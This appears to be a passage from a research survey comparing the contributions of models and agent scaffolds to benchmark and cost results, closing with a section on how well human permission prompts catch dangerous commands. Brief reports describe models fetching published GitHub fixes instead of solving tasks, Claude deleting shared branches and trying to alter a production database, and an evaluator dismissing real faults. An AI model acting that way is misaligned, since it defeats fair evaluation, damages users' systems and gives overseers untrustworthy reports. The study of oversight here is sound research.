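The main *MedicalHarness* experiment has the most complete design. It ran five open models, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, in each of five released scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw, Hermes and ZeroClaw. Each model-scaffold pair attempted all 107 medical tasks three times, for 8,025 runs in total. Averaged over the four types of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in results, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

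How much of the variation in results came from the model and how much from the scaffold depended heavily on the task. When the task was to find one fact in a long patient history, the scaffold accounted for 25% of the variation, or 40% including its interaction with the model. GPT-OSS-120B found the right fact 36% of the time in ZeroClaw and 80% in Claude Code. On clinical data work, where few runs succeeded, differences between reruns accounted for 40% of the variation and the model for 36%.

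With all five models included, changing the model moved scores more than changing the scaffold on every type of task. The ratio of the scaffold's effect (HV) to the model's effect (MV) ranged from 0.18 for calculations to 0.64 for retrieval. But leaving out two of the five models raises the retrieval ratio to 1.45, which means the scaffold matters more than the model for retrieval.

No scaffold was best overall. Wang and colleagues compared the top two scaffolds for each of the 20 combinations of model and task type. The leader was clearly ahead in only two, and in both it was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B.

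Public leaderboards cover more systems, but the teams that submit results choose their own combinations. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The method estimates the chance p that a system solves a task from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{model} + \text{scaffold} + \text{pair} - \text{task difficulty}.$$

The pair term includes the interaction between model and scaffold, but also run-to-run variation and any other difference between submissions, such as an unrecorded change of scaffold version.

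Across all 166 systems, the scaffold seemed to account for 38% of the variation in ability. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. If a model has run only in its developer's own scaffold, a good score could be due to the model or the scaffold. Bulut repeated the analysis on the 35 systems in which every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold at least two models, and the scaffold's share fell to 14%. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks on which models and scaffolds overlap much more, gave a similar result.

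| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair or interaction | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 systems | 53% | 38% | 9% | included in pair |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping systems | 81% | 14% | 5% | included in pair |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 143 systems | 88% | 8% | 4% | included in pair |

The 14% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The model's share is higher on the leaderboards than in the medical study, probably in part because the leaderboards cover a wider range of models. Teams submitted the SWE-bench systems over almost three years, and success rates ranged from 0.4% to 79%.

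Bulut also used the estimates to predict results for pairs whose model and scaffold had each appeared in other pairs but not together. Knowing the scaffold added little to knowing the model. On Terminal-Bench, the predictions were off by 4.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 for averaging the same model's other results. On SWE-bench, they were off by 7.4 points, slightly worse than the 7.2 for the simple average.

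### What controlling for price removes

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports accuracy and cost for several benchmarks. They first predicted each system's score from the benchmark and the logarithm of the system's cost, which explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

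Controlling for cost removes much of the measured difference between models, because stronger models usually cost more per token. If a model costs ten times as much as another and scores 20 points higher, the regression can attribute most of those points to cost. The effect attributed to the model is then only how much better or worse it does than its cost predicts, which Gundlach and colleagues call its "algorithmic efficiency". Controlling for cost also removes some of the scaffold's effect, because a scaffold that uses more tokens costs more to run.

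The result is useful to someone who wants the most accuracy from a fixed budget. It does not help an airline decide whether a more expensive model would make fewer mistakes, because the regression removes most of that difference.

The design also favours scaffolds because most of them ran on only one benchmark. The regression could therefore fit each scaffold's effect to that benchmark, while each model had a single effect across all benchmarks. Most comparisons were between a scaffold built for the benchmark and the same general-purpose scaffold, in which the model acts by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their results depend on this baseline and that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. They describe the analysis as a first pass.

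*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 30,000 runs from the same leaderboard without controlling for price. It estimated a probability of about 50% that models varied more than scaffolds. Most of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, too few to estimate the variation among scaffolds precisely.

They also measured how similarly two scaffolds rank the same models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific computing. The Online-Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from near 0 to 0.58. Even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the rankings by at most 0.10, because the uncertainty comes from having so few scaffolds.

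### Comparing a new scaffold with a rerun

If each model runs only once in each scaffold, a difference between scaffolds may be due to chance. Liu and Han (2026) measured such chance differences in *What Does a Harness Buy?* They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line, and then repeated many of the runs unchanged. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified had a different outcome on the second run.

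| Change between the two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Different scaffold | 13% |
| Different model | 26% |

Most of these changes cancelled out when averaged over the seven models, and no two scaffolds differed detectably in average success rate. On a larger set of 445 tasks, run with four of the models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2).

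Liu and Han also looked for tasks that one scaffold reliably solves and another doesn't. They ran two Qwen models twice in each scaffold and found 12 cases in which two scaffolds got different results on a task both times. In five of the 12, the same scaffold solved the task both times, about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models in the same way, the same model solved the task both times in 10 of 15 cases.

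Comparing scaffolds on a single run can easily give a misleading result. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but in the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. When the two runs were combined, no difference was significant.

Small tests make this problem worse. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one model's score changed by up to 27 points between scaffolds, but the test had only 15 tasks, so 27 points meant four tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a test of 45 tasks would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time. A test of 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five.

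The three scaffolds they compared are also all mature, widely used products, so the choice between them can make little difference to the results, as in the second row of the invented table. The finding doesn't show that a poorly built scaffold would do as well.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that replacing even a minimal scaffold may not improve results. On 58 chains of coding requests, no model had a higher success rate in another scaffold than in the minimal mini-SWE-agent. Seven of the 12 comparisons showed no clear difference and five showed a loss. The largest loss was 29 points, when GLM-5.3-Flash ran in Codex.

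### Effects that cancel in the average

A scaffold with no average advantage can still help one model and harm another. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. This may be partly because OpenCode limits the length of a response and doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the limit, which ended 34 runs, 33 of which failed. Claude Code also has a limit, but it prompts the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, however, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent.

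The effect can also change direction with the type of task. Companies that sell models often provide scaffolds for them, and many developers assume that the two work best together. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested this on 80 private coding tasks, with two runs of each:

| Tasks solved | Vendor's scaffold | Neutral scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% |

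Neither difference was statistically significant, although the intervals allow for a real one of up to 10 points for Claude and 7 for GPT-5.5.

Claude's near-tie came from two opposite results. Anthropic's scaffold was 9 points behind on 61 tasks taken from working software and almost 24 points ahead on 19 programming contest problems. With equal numbers of each, it would have been about 7 points ahead overall. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so the pattern needs a new test. The 80 tasks were also unrepresentative, since the vendors' two systems had disagreed on 30% of them in an initial screening but on only 9% of the full collection.

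Consistency was also similar in the two scaffolds. Among tasks with two graded runs in each scaffold, Claude solved 42.3% both times in Anthropic's and 44.9% in the neutral one. But 32 of 160 runs in the neutral scaffold reached the 20-minute limit before Claude finished, compared with one in Anthropic's. Eleven of those 32 had already produced a correct solution, so the success rate doesn't fully reflect a difference that someone waiting for the assistant would notice.

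### Weak baselines and unequal tools

The largest gaps often come from comparisons that put one scaffold at a clear disadvantage. Liu and Han cite a study in which a scaffold scored 19.1% when it was minimally connected to the benchmark and 73.4% when it was fully connected. A comparison that used the minimal connection would have mostly measured how well the researchers had set up the test.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions from the first two levels of GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and found gaps of up to 28 points. The baseline scaffold, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress, with the same model in every role. In the third, the model writes a full plan before it acts.

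A software fault ended many of the Claude runs early, and the gaps depend on how one counts them:

| Gap between best and worst scaffold, level 2 | Faulty runs count as failures | Faulty runs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
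| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

The second column is probably too low for the Claude models, because some of the interrupted runs would have succeeded. The third may be too high, because the fault occurred when a model fetched web pages, and questions that require more fetching may be harder.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had web search and a text editor. For Opus, both planning scaffolds had almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct. Most of the 28-point gap is therefore between scaffolds with different tools, and we can't tell from the study how much of it comes from planning. Starace acknowledges this problem.

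Starace also turned reasoning off for every model, so the planning scaffolds may have done something that current models often do themselves. Because each gap compares the best of three scaffolds with the worst, chance would produce some gap, but several are too large to be due to chance, and the scaffold's effect clearly differed between models.

### Small shares and large effects on safety tests

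*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studied whether scaffolds change models' scores on tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and unnecessary refusals. In the October 2026 version, six models answered questions directly and in three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation, and the scaffold explained 0.5%.

One scaffold, map-reduce, had a considerable effect despite the 0.5% figure. It lowered the share of safe answers from 75.9% without a scaffold to 68.6%, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. The share was 75.1% in a ReAct loop and 75.0% when a second call to the model criticised the answer.

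The share is small because it is measured against the variation among individual answers, each of which is either safe or unsafe. When 74% of answers are safe, the variance of individual answers is about 0.19. The variance of the four averages is about 0.0009, which is less than 0.5% of 0.19. Wang and colleagues averaged scores over many tasks before dividing up the variation, which removed most of the differences between individual answers, so their 12% for the scaffold can't be compared directly with the share here.

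Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and combines the answers. This lowers the score partly because the splitting usually removes the multiple-choice options, so the model answers a different kind of question. On the truthfulness test, the share of correct answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%.

In a separate experiment with 4,400 answers, Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. Without the options, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on the flattery test and from 94.3% to 99.2% on the bias test. These gaps are larger than the average effects of the ReAct and critic scaffolds. But software graded the multiple-choice answers and another model graded the open ones, so some of the gaps may come from the difference in grading.

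The averages again hide opposite effects. On the flattery test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The questions are also short, and a model can answer most of them in one step, so they provide little evidence about long tasks.

### Larger differences in cost

Scaffolds with similar success rates can differ greatly in cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold changed success rates by at most 8 percentage points but changed the number of tokens used 40-fold. Gundlach and colleagues report that a specialised scaffold sometimes matched the accuracy of the general one at about a hundredth of the cost. Because they measured performance for a given price, their conclusion that scaffolds matter more conflicts less with the other studies than it first appears to.

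In Liu and Han's study, the effect of the scaffold on cost depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 cost less than 10% more in the most expensive scaffold than in the cheapest, while GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in the most expensive scaffold as in the cheapest. Over two runs of the 45 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts with Claude Code and 36 with OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode.

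Token use depends partly on the instructions and tool descriptions that a scaffold sends with every step. These take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. A scaffold with shorter instructions can still use more tokens overall if the model takes more steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because of its growing history.

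Cost figures also need checking. Arjmandi withdrew an earlier estimate because the software had counted some tokens twice. In the corrected version, the neutral scaffold cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's. But 58 runs have no usage records, and the true ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which scaffold those runs used.

A cheaper scaffold can improve reliability indirectly. If it solves as many tasks at a third of the price, an operator can make three attempts for the price of one with the more expensive scaffold, which helps when a good verifier can choose among them.

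### Why governance has no share

None of these studies includes governance as a separate source of variation. Arjmandi, for example, turned off the vendors' approval and sandboxing features so that every scaffold would run under the same conditions.

A control that applies to every run also accounts for none of the difference in results, even if the results would be invalid without it. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. They discarded those runs and blocked network access in all later ones, for every model and scaffold.

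To estimate how much governance contributes, researchers would have to run several models in several scaffolds, each with and without the same gates, and record violations as well as completed tasks. In their power-grid study, Mylonas and colleagues tested four models with the governance layer but removed it for only one, so their results can't show whether a better model would need the layer less.

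## Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve

Estimates of a scaffold's contribution apply to the models in the experiment, which developers replace within months. One prediction is that the gain from a scaffold will shrink as stronger models do more of its work themselves. Cherny, for example, has remarked that the next model wipes out the gain. A competing prediction is that the gain will grow because stronger models make better use of what a scaffold provides. On τ-bench, for example, GPT-4o benefited far more than the weaker GPT-3.5 from having the airline's policy in its prompt.

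An engineer at Anthropic who was getting Claude to build whole applications over several hours removed parts of the scaffold as the models improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, so the scaffold kept starting fresh sessions with handover notes. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer removed the restarts. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped splitting the work into one feature at a time, and the model still worked coherently for over two hours.

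The engineer kept two parts of the scaffold, the planner and the evaluator. Without the planner, the model built a less ambitious application. The evaluator, a separate agent that clicks through the application and reports faults, was unnecessary on work that Opus 4.6 could do well alone. But on a music program, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. The engineer concluded that the range of useful scaffolds "doesn't shrink as models improve. Instead, it moves". This is one person's judgement from a handful of builds.

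### One scaffold, a strong model and a cheap one

*Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026) provides the clearest case of a scaffold helping only the weaker model. The task was to build a web service that handles product searches, checks the data going in and out, calls a separate ordering service and publishes the first product it finds to a message queue. Every run began with the same written brief. In half of the runs, the scaffold also supplied interface specifications, examples, and tools that tested the code while the model worked. Jain then ran 178 acceptance tests that the models had not seen, and accepted an application only if it passed them all.

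GPT-6 Sol, a frontier model, succeeded in all ten runs without the scaffold and all ten with it. The scaffold raised its average cost from $0.406 to $2.679 a run and nearly tripled the time per run. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, succeeded in three of ten runs without the scaffold and in all ten with it. Luna with the scaffold cost $0.273 a run, about a third less than Sol without it.

Chance alone would produce a difference as large as Luna's only about three times in a thousand. But ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, so the experiment can't show that Luna with the scaffold is as reliable as Sol. It also covers only one task. Because the scaffold supplied documents as well as test results, we can't tell which Luna needed.

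Jain founded Specmatic, which sells tools for testing software against interface specifications, and had expected the scaffold to help and to save tokens. The finding that it did not help Sol therefore goes against Jain's commercial interest.

Sol also had no room to improve. A scaffold can add successes only where the model would otherwise fail, so the scaffold's benefit on any fixed task must approach zero as the model's success rate without it approaches 100%. On a harder task, Sol might need the scaffold as much as Luna did here.

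However, a scaffold may not make up for a weaker model on harder work. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compared models in specially tuned scaffolds with stronger alternatives, such as larger models from the same family. On two benchmarks, the tuned scaffolds came close to or beat the stronger alternatives overall, but did not beat them on the hard questions. In one case, tuning raised average accuracy but made the system worse at solving hard problems.

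### Repairing code and writing it from scratch

Several comparisons on coding tasks support the prediction that scaffolds add less as models improve. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first looked at the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. The table shows how much each fuller scaffold raised a model's score above its score with the minimal mini-SWE-agent. The share of failures removed, calculated here from their figures, adjusts for stronger models having fewer failures left to fix.

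| Scaffold | Gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gain with Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 13.6 points (29% of failures) | 5.5 points (16%) |
| SWE-agent | 9.6 points (20%) | 4.1 points (12%) |
| Entry listed as "Tools" | 10.4 points (22%) | 7.5 points (21%) |

OpenHands and SWE-agent helped the stronger model less than the weaker one, both in points gained and in the share of failures removed. The third scaffold removed about a fifth of the failures with either model, so it added fewer points with the stronger model mostly because that model started from a higher score.

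Hu and colleagues then ran ten models on 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using both mini-SWE-agent and the fuller OpenCode. Among five Qwen models, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 percentage points (18 tasks) with the weakest to 2.7 (8 tasks) with the strongest, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model has to reach a certain level before it can use a complex scaffold, and that beyond a higher level it no longer needs one.

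The choice of scaffold also mattered less for OpenAI's larger models. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, moving from a plain command-line scaffold to OpenAI's Codex raised GPT-5.4's score from 50.5% to 54.7%. The same change raised the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 38.3% to 50.7% and the smallest, nano, from 37.4% to 52.1%. The largest model's lead over the smallest shrank from 13 points to less than 3.

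The trend is weaker across companies. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) used results from the finance company Ramp to compare 13 models in their own scaffolds and in a generic one. More capable models tended to lose fewer points in the generic scaffold, but capability explained only 30% of the variation, and the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8, although they scored almost the same on a general capability index.

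On more open-ended work, Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In ProgramBench, a model has to recreate an entire program from scratch, using a working copy of the original to see how it behaves. In GitTaskBench, it has to work out how to use an existing project's code to reach a goal. OpenCode consistently helped only the stronger models on these tests. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on the full ProgramBench from 45.1 to 52.5, a gain of more than 7 points, compared with 0.6 on repairs.

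In the logs, even strong models often examined the original program far too much or far too little when using the minimal scaffold, which may explain why they benefited. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max ran 133 checks on the original and passed only 25% of the tests. With NanoHarness, a scaffold that Hu and colleagues built for the study, it ran 43 checks and passed 68%. In another task, NanoHarness increased the checks from 3 to 45, and the pass rate rose from 62% to 75%.

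More scaffolding didn't always help. Adding sub-agents for specific tasks, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised the two strongest models' scores by 4.5 and 5.9 points. Compressing the context lowered their scores by 3.9 and 4.9 points, probably because it removed details the models needed later.

The type of task may also matter because fault repair has been a standard test for years, and Hu and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models on it specifically. If so, the declining gains on repair show that training for a particular kind of work can replace some of the help a scaffold gives, and similar training could later do the same for open-ended projects. Every model in the experiments also ran without extended reasoning, so the results may overstate how much help current models need.

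### A prediction that failed

Starace tested the question more formally by publicly preregistering the prediction that the most capable models would show smaller gaps between their best and worst scaffolds.

On the easier questions from GAIA, the gap for Anthropic's models shrank with capability, as predicted, once Starace excluded runs that a software fault had ended. It was 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the most capable. On the harder questions it did not shrink, and Opus had the largest gap. A statistical test on both difficulty levels together confirmed that the effect of scaffolds differed between models, but most of the other models gained less than Opus from the two planning scaffolds.

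These results fit the view that a scaffold helps most on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. Opus got 83% of the easier questions right with the simplest scaffold, which left little room for improvement. But the unequal tools and lack of reasoning in Starace's experiment weaken this evidence.

The gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds reflects harm as well as help. Haiku's large gap on the easier questions came mainly from one scaffold that cut its accuracy to 23% by making it write a complete plan before acting. A weak model can therefore be very sensitive to scaffolds because some require things it can't do.

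Two other studies found no simple decline in the benefit of scaffolds as models improve. In *The Harness Effect*, Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) tested six models in a scaffold from the company Writer. The models that started out strongest gained the most quality. The correlation was almost perfect (0.99), but there were only 22 tasks, the average gain was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the study appears to come from Writer itself. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) found no steady trend in 432 runs. A frontier chat model did best with a light scaffold, while a frontier reasoning model did best with a strict one.

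### Why small models don't settle it

Very small models seem a good place to look for a trend, because they need so much help. But Wang and Huang, who tested such models in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, concluded that their data could not show whether scaffolds matter more or less as models grow. Depending on the calculation, the same results appear to show a fall, a rise or a peak:

- The lead of Mingbird, the best scaffold, over its closest rival fell from 0.46 with the smallest model to 0.07 with the largest. But Mingbird was already close to the maximum score with the largest model, so its rivals had more room to improve.
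- The gap between the best and worst scaffolds rose from 0.65 to 0.78. But the worst, mini-SWE-agent, required a reply format that three of the four models rarely managed, so its score stayed low while the others improved.
- The gap was widest at 3.7 billion parameters. But that model came from a different family, so the peak may have nothing to do with size.

Wang and Huang built Mingbird, which gives them an interest in the ranking, though not in this inconclusive result.

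Wang and Huang's logs do include examples of help that larger models need less. In a rival scaffold, the smallest model ran a command to list a folder, which failed, then repeated it 273 times until its context was full. Mingbird blocks repeated calls. When Wang and Huang switched off one of its blocking rules, the smallest model produced no files on eight of 18 tasks for which it had produced some with the rule on. Their earlier paper, *Mingbird*, describes this as procedural control that a large model supplies for itself.

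### Teaching a model to work without its scaffold

Researchers can test absorption directly by training a model on what it does inside a scaffold and then taking the scaffold away. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, did this in four steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct solutions to a puzzle.
2. They put it in a scaffold that called it many times, kept track of the search and went back when a path looked bad. The model and scaffold together were the "teacher".
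3. They recorded the teacher's runs as transcripts, including the wrong turns.
4. They trained a "student" model to write out such a transcript, and the answer, without the scaffold.

The puzzles were completing strings of nested brackets and solving Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes through a maze. A student the same size as the original model never matched the teacher. A student that started untrained did worse than the original model without a scaffold, and one that started as a copy of that model hardly improved. More transcripts, longer training and different mixtures of data did not close the gap.

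Three other changes narrowed or closed the gap. Larger students matched the teacher and eventually beat it. A student the same size as the teacher could learn a simpler scaffold, which deleted a fixed number of symbols after an error, as long as the test strings resembled the training ones. In a separate test on arithmetic with 20 operations, a model that had learned to write out 19 or 20 of the steps did as well alone as in a scaffold.

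Gai and colleagues also prove that some scaffolds do things no model of a certain kind can learn to do alone. One example is deciding whether it is possible to drive from one place to another on a map of N places joined by one-way streets. The scaffold keeps a list of the places reached so far and, for each one, queries the model about whether a street leads directly from it to each other place. The model can look up each answer on the map, and the scaffold needs at most N² queries.

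Without the scaffold, the model has to answer the whole question from the map. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes its input in a fixed number of layers. This limits it to TC⁰, a class of computations that a circuit can do in a fixed number of stages however large the input is. Finding a route is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can answer correctly for every map in a single pass.

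A short chain of reasoning would not help. If the chain may be c log₂ n symbols long for an input of length n, and each symbol comes from an alphabet of size A, the number of possible chains is

$$A^{c\log_2 n} = n^{c\log_2 A}.$$

This number grows only as a power of n, so a circuit could check every possible chain at once with only a couple of extra stages. Short reasoning therefore adds nothing that TC⁰ didn't already allow.

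The proof doesn't cover models that reason for much longer, as many current ones do, and the arithmetic experiment suggests that longer reasoning can close the gap. The proof is also about getting every possible map right, and a model that can't do that may still do well on the maps it is given.

Gai and colleagues saw a similar gap on competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 31% of the problems alone. A scaffold that made 85 calls and combined many attempts into one answer raised this to 43.6%, but a student model of the same size levelled off at about 36%. A student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap, but it was probably better at mathematics to begin with, so this doesn't prove that it absorbed the scaffold.

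### A model that learned its scaffold's habits

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, had more success without using a larger model. They worked with Qwen3.5-9B on spreadsheets, simulated phone and web applications, and a chemistry task. The model averaged 23.3% in a minimal scaffold and 41.7% in scaffolds specialised for each type of task. During training, a reviewing agent used the specialised scaffolds' guidance to correct the model's proposed actions before they ran. After learning from these corrected runs, the model scored 44.3% in the minimal scaffold alone and used 27–86% fewer tokens.

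The two studies conflict less than they seem. Gai and colleagues required the student to reproduce a long search with no outside help. Ye and colleagues let the trained model keep a scaffold that ran its commands and returned the results, so it could work in many steps and react to what happened. The model mainly had to learn better habits, such as checking a result before finishing. It's less clear how far these habits would carry over to other work, since the test tasks came from the same three benchmarks as the training tasks.

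### What training can't absorb

Some of what a scaffold provides can't be stored in a model's parameters. However good a model is, other software still has to look up a booking that a customer made after the model's training ended.

Similarly, a model can learn to predict whether its code will work, and to request a test when it is unsure, but only running the code shows what it does. The Anthropic engineer found that Claude readily praised its own work. In early runs, even the separate evaluator would find real faults and then dismiss them as unimportant. That leniency may fade with training. But Claude also couldn't hear the music program's output, and reviewing the code, however carefully, could not replace listening to it.

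A model can learn to respect permissions, but training can't guarantee that it will. In the training method Ye and colleagues describe, a scaffold rule that blocks risky actions becomes a warning to the reviewing agent, which corrects the model's proposal. The specialised scaffold is removed after training. By then the model may have learned to avoid such actions, but nothing stops it if it proposes one. If an airline replaced its check on basic economy tickets with this kind of training, a rule that had always been enforced would hold only as often as the model followed it.

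As models improve, a scaffold may need fewer reminders and fixed procedures, but it still needs software to look things up, run tests and block forbidden actions.

### Models trained inside a scaffold

Many developers now train a model in the scaffold it will use, which makes it much harder to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, studied this with ALFWorld, the text game about household tasks. Their plainest scaffold gave one-line descriptions of the tools. The richest explained each tool in detail, listed the currently possible actions and stated what the model was carrying. Before any further training, GPT-5 Mini gained more from the richer scaffolds than two small Qwen models did, as the second prediction suggests.

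The researchers then trained the Qwen models in each scaffold. A 7-billion-parameter model trained in the plain scaffold and given the richest one only after training scored 22.5 points lower than one that had the richest scaffold throughout. A 3-billion-parameter model trained in the richest scaffold beat the 7-billion-parameter model trained in the plain one by 14.1 points. We can't credit these gains to the model or the scaffold alone, because the scaffold changed what the model learned.

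Training in one scaffold can also make a model perform worse when its tools change. When Kim and colleagues renamed the tools and merged 13 of them into five, one version of the 7-billion-parameter model, trained in the plain scaffold, completed 2.7% of tasks, compared with 13.5% for the untrained model. Models trained in the richest scaffold did better, but that scaffold's list of possible actions came from the game's simulator, and most real tasks have no equivalent.

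*CoTrace* (2026) shows how testing a model in only one scaffold can mislead an evaluator. The researchers developed a model and its scaffold together, then tested the model on software repair tasks. In a different scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, the original model solved 34.7% of the tasks, and a version trained on example runs solved 24.7%. The trained version solved 35.0% in the scaffold developed alongside it. An evaluator who used only mini-SWE-agent would conclude that training had made the model much worse. Much of the gap between the two scaffolds probably came from runs that ended without a proposed fix. There were 155 such runs in mini-SWE-agent and 64 in the model's own scaffold.

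The same problem affects commercial models. OpenAI's smaller models may have gained so much from Codex because Codex is a better scaffold, or because OpenAI trained them to use it. To separate these explanations, an evaluator would need to test the same model with and without that training in both scaffolds, but companies rarely release the version without it.

Some of what a model learns carries over to other scaffolds. In *Harness-S* (2026), a small model trained on several related scaffolds still outperformed differently trained versions in Claude Code and OpenClaw, although it scored lower there than in its own scaffold. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) also trained models across several scaffolds, but could not establish whether the gains extended to a scaffold not used in training. Arjmandi found near-ties between vendors' scaffolds and a neutral one,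 which suggests that the strongest models may depend less on a familiar scaffold.

Scaffolds can also become specialised for one model. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) used automated search to build scaffolds for finding and fixing security flaws. The scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised the success rate of the weaker Gemma-4-31B by 24.5 points, but one built for Gemma raised it by 32.2. The Muse-Glimmer scaffold lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. An operator who keeps an old scaffold after switching to a better model could therefore end up with a less reliable assistant, and should test the new combination before relying on it.

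## Whether human oversight, audits and law make assistants more reliable in use

A gate in code can hold a refund until somebody approves it, but a person has to decide whether the refund is right. Other people have to choose what needs approval, check that the gate works and cover the losses from mistakes that get through. The power-grid study didn't test how well people do these jobs, because a program gave every approval.

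### Users approve almost every request

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. An attentive user could notice that the model has misunderstood what a command will affect or is doing more than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. In one, Claude deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction. In another, it tried to alter a production database.

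Users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to that article, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful reviewers can also have high approval rates. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99.9% of them. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them a command they should refuse.

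Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command in a permission prompt, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, and about 5% when they had already answered 50 or more prompts.

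The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so a mistake had no consequences for them, and professionals protecting their own systems might do better. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome a poor human score, because it published the result while making automated approval its default. But even if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

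Approval also costs time, and the cost per mistake caught rises as models improve. If a share e of an assistant's actions are wrong and the reviewer catches a share c of those, the reviewer has to look at an average of

$$\frac{1}{e\,c}$$

actions to stop one mistake. With 1% of actions wrong and the testers' catch rate, that is about 735 reviews. With a model that makes half as many mistakes, it is about 1,470, and the reviewer has even less reason to expect a problem. Many users avoid the work altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

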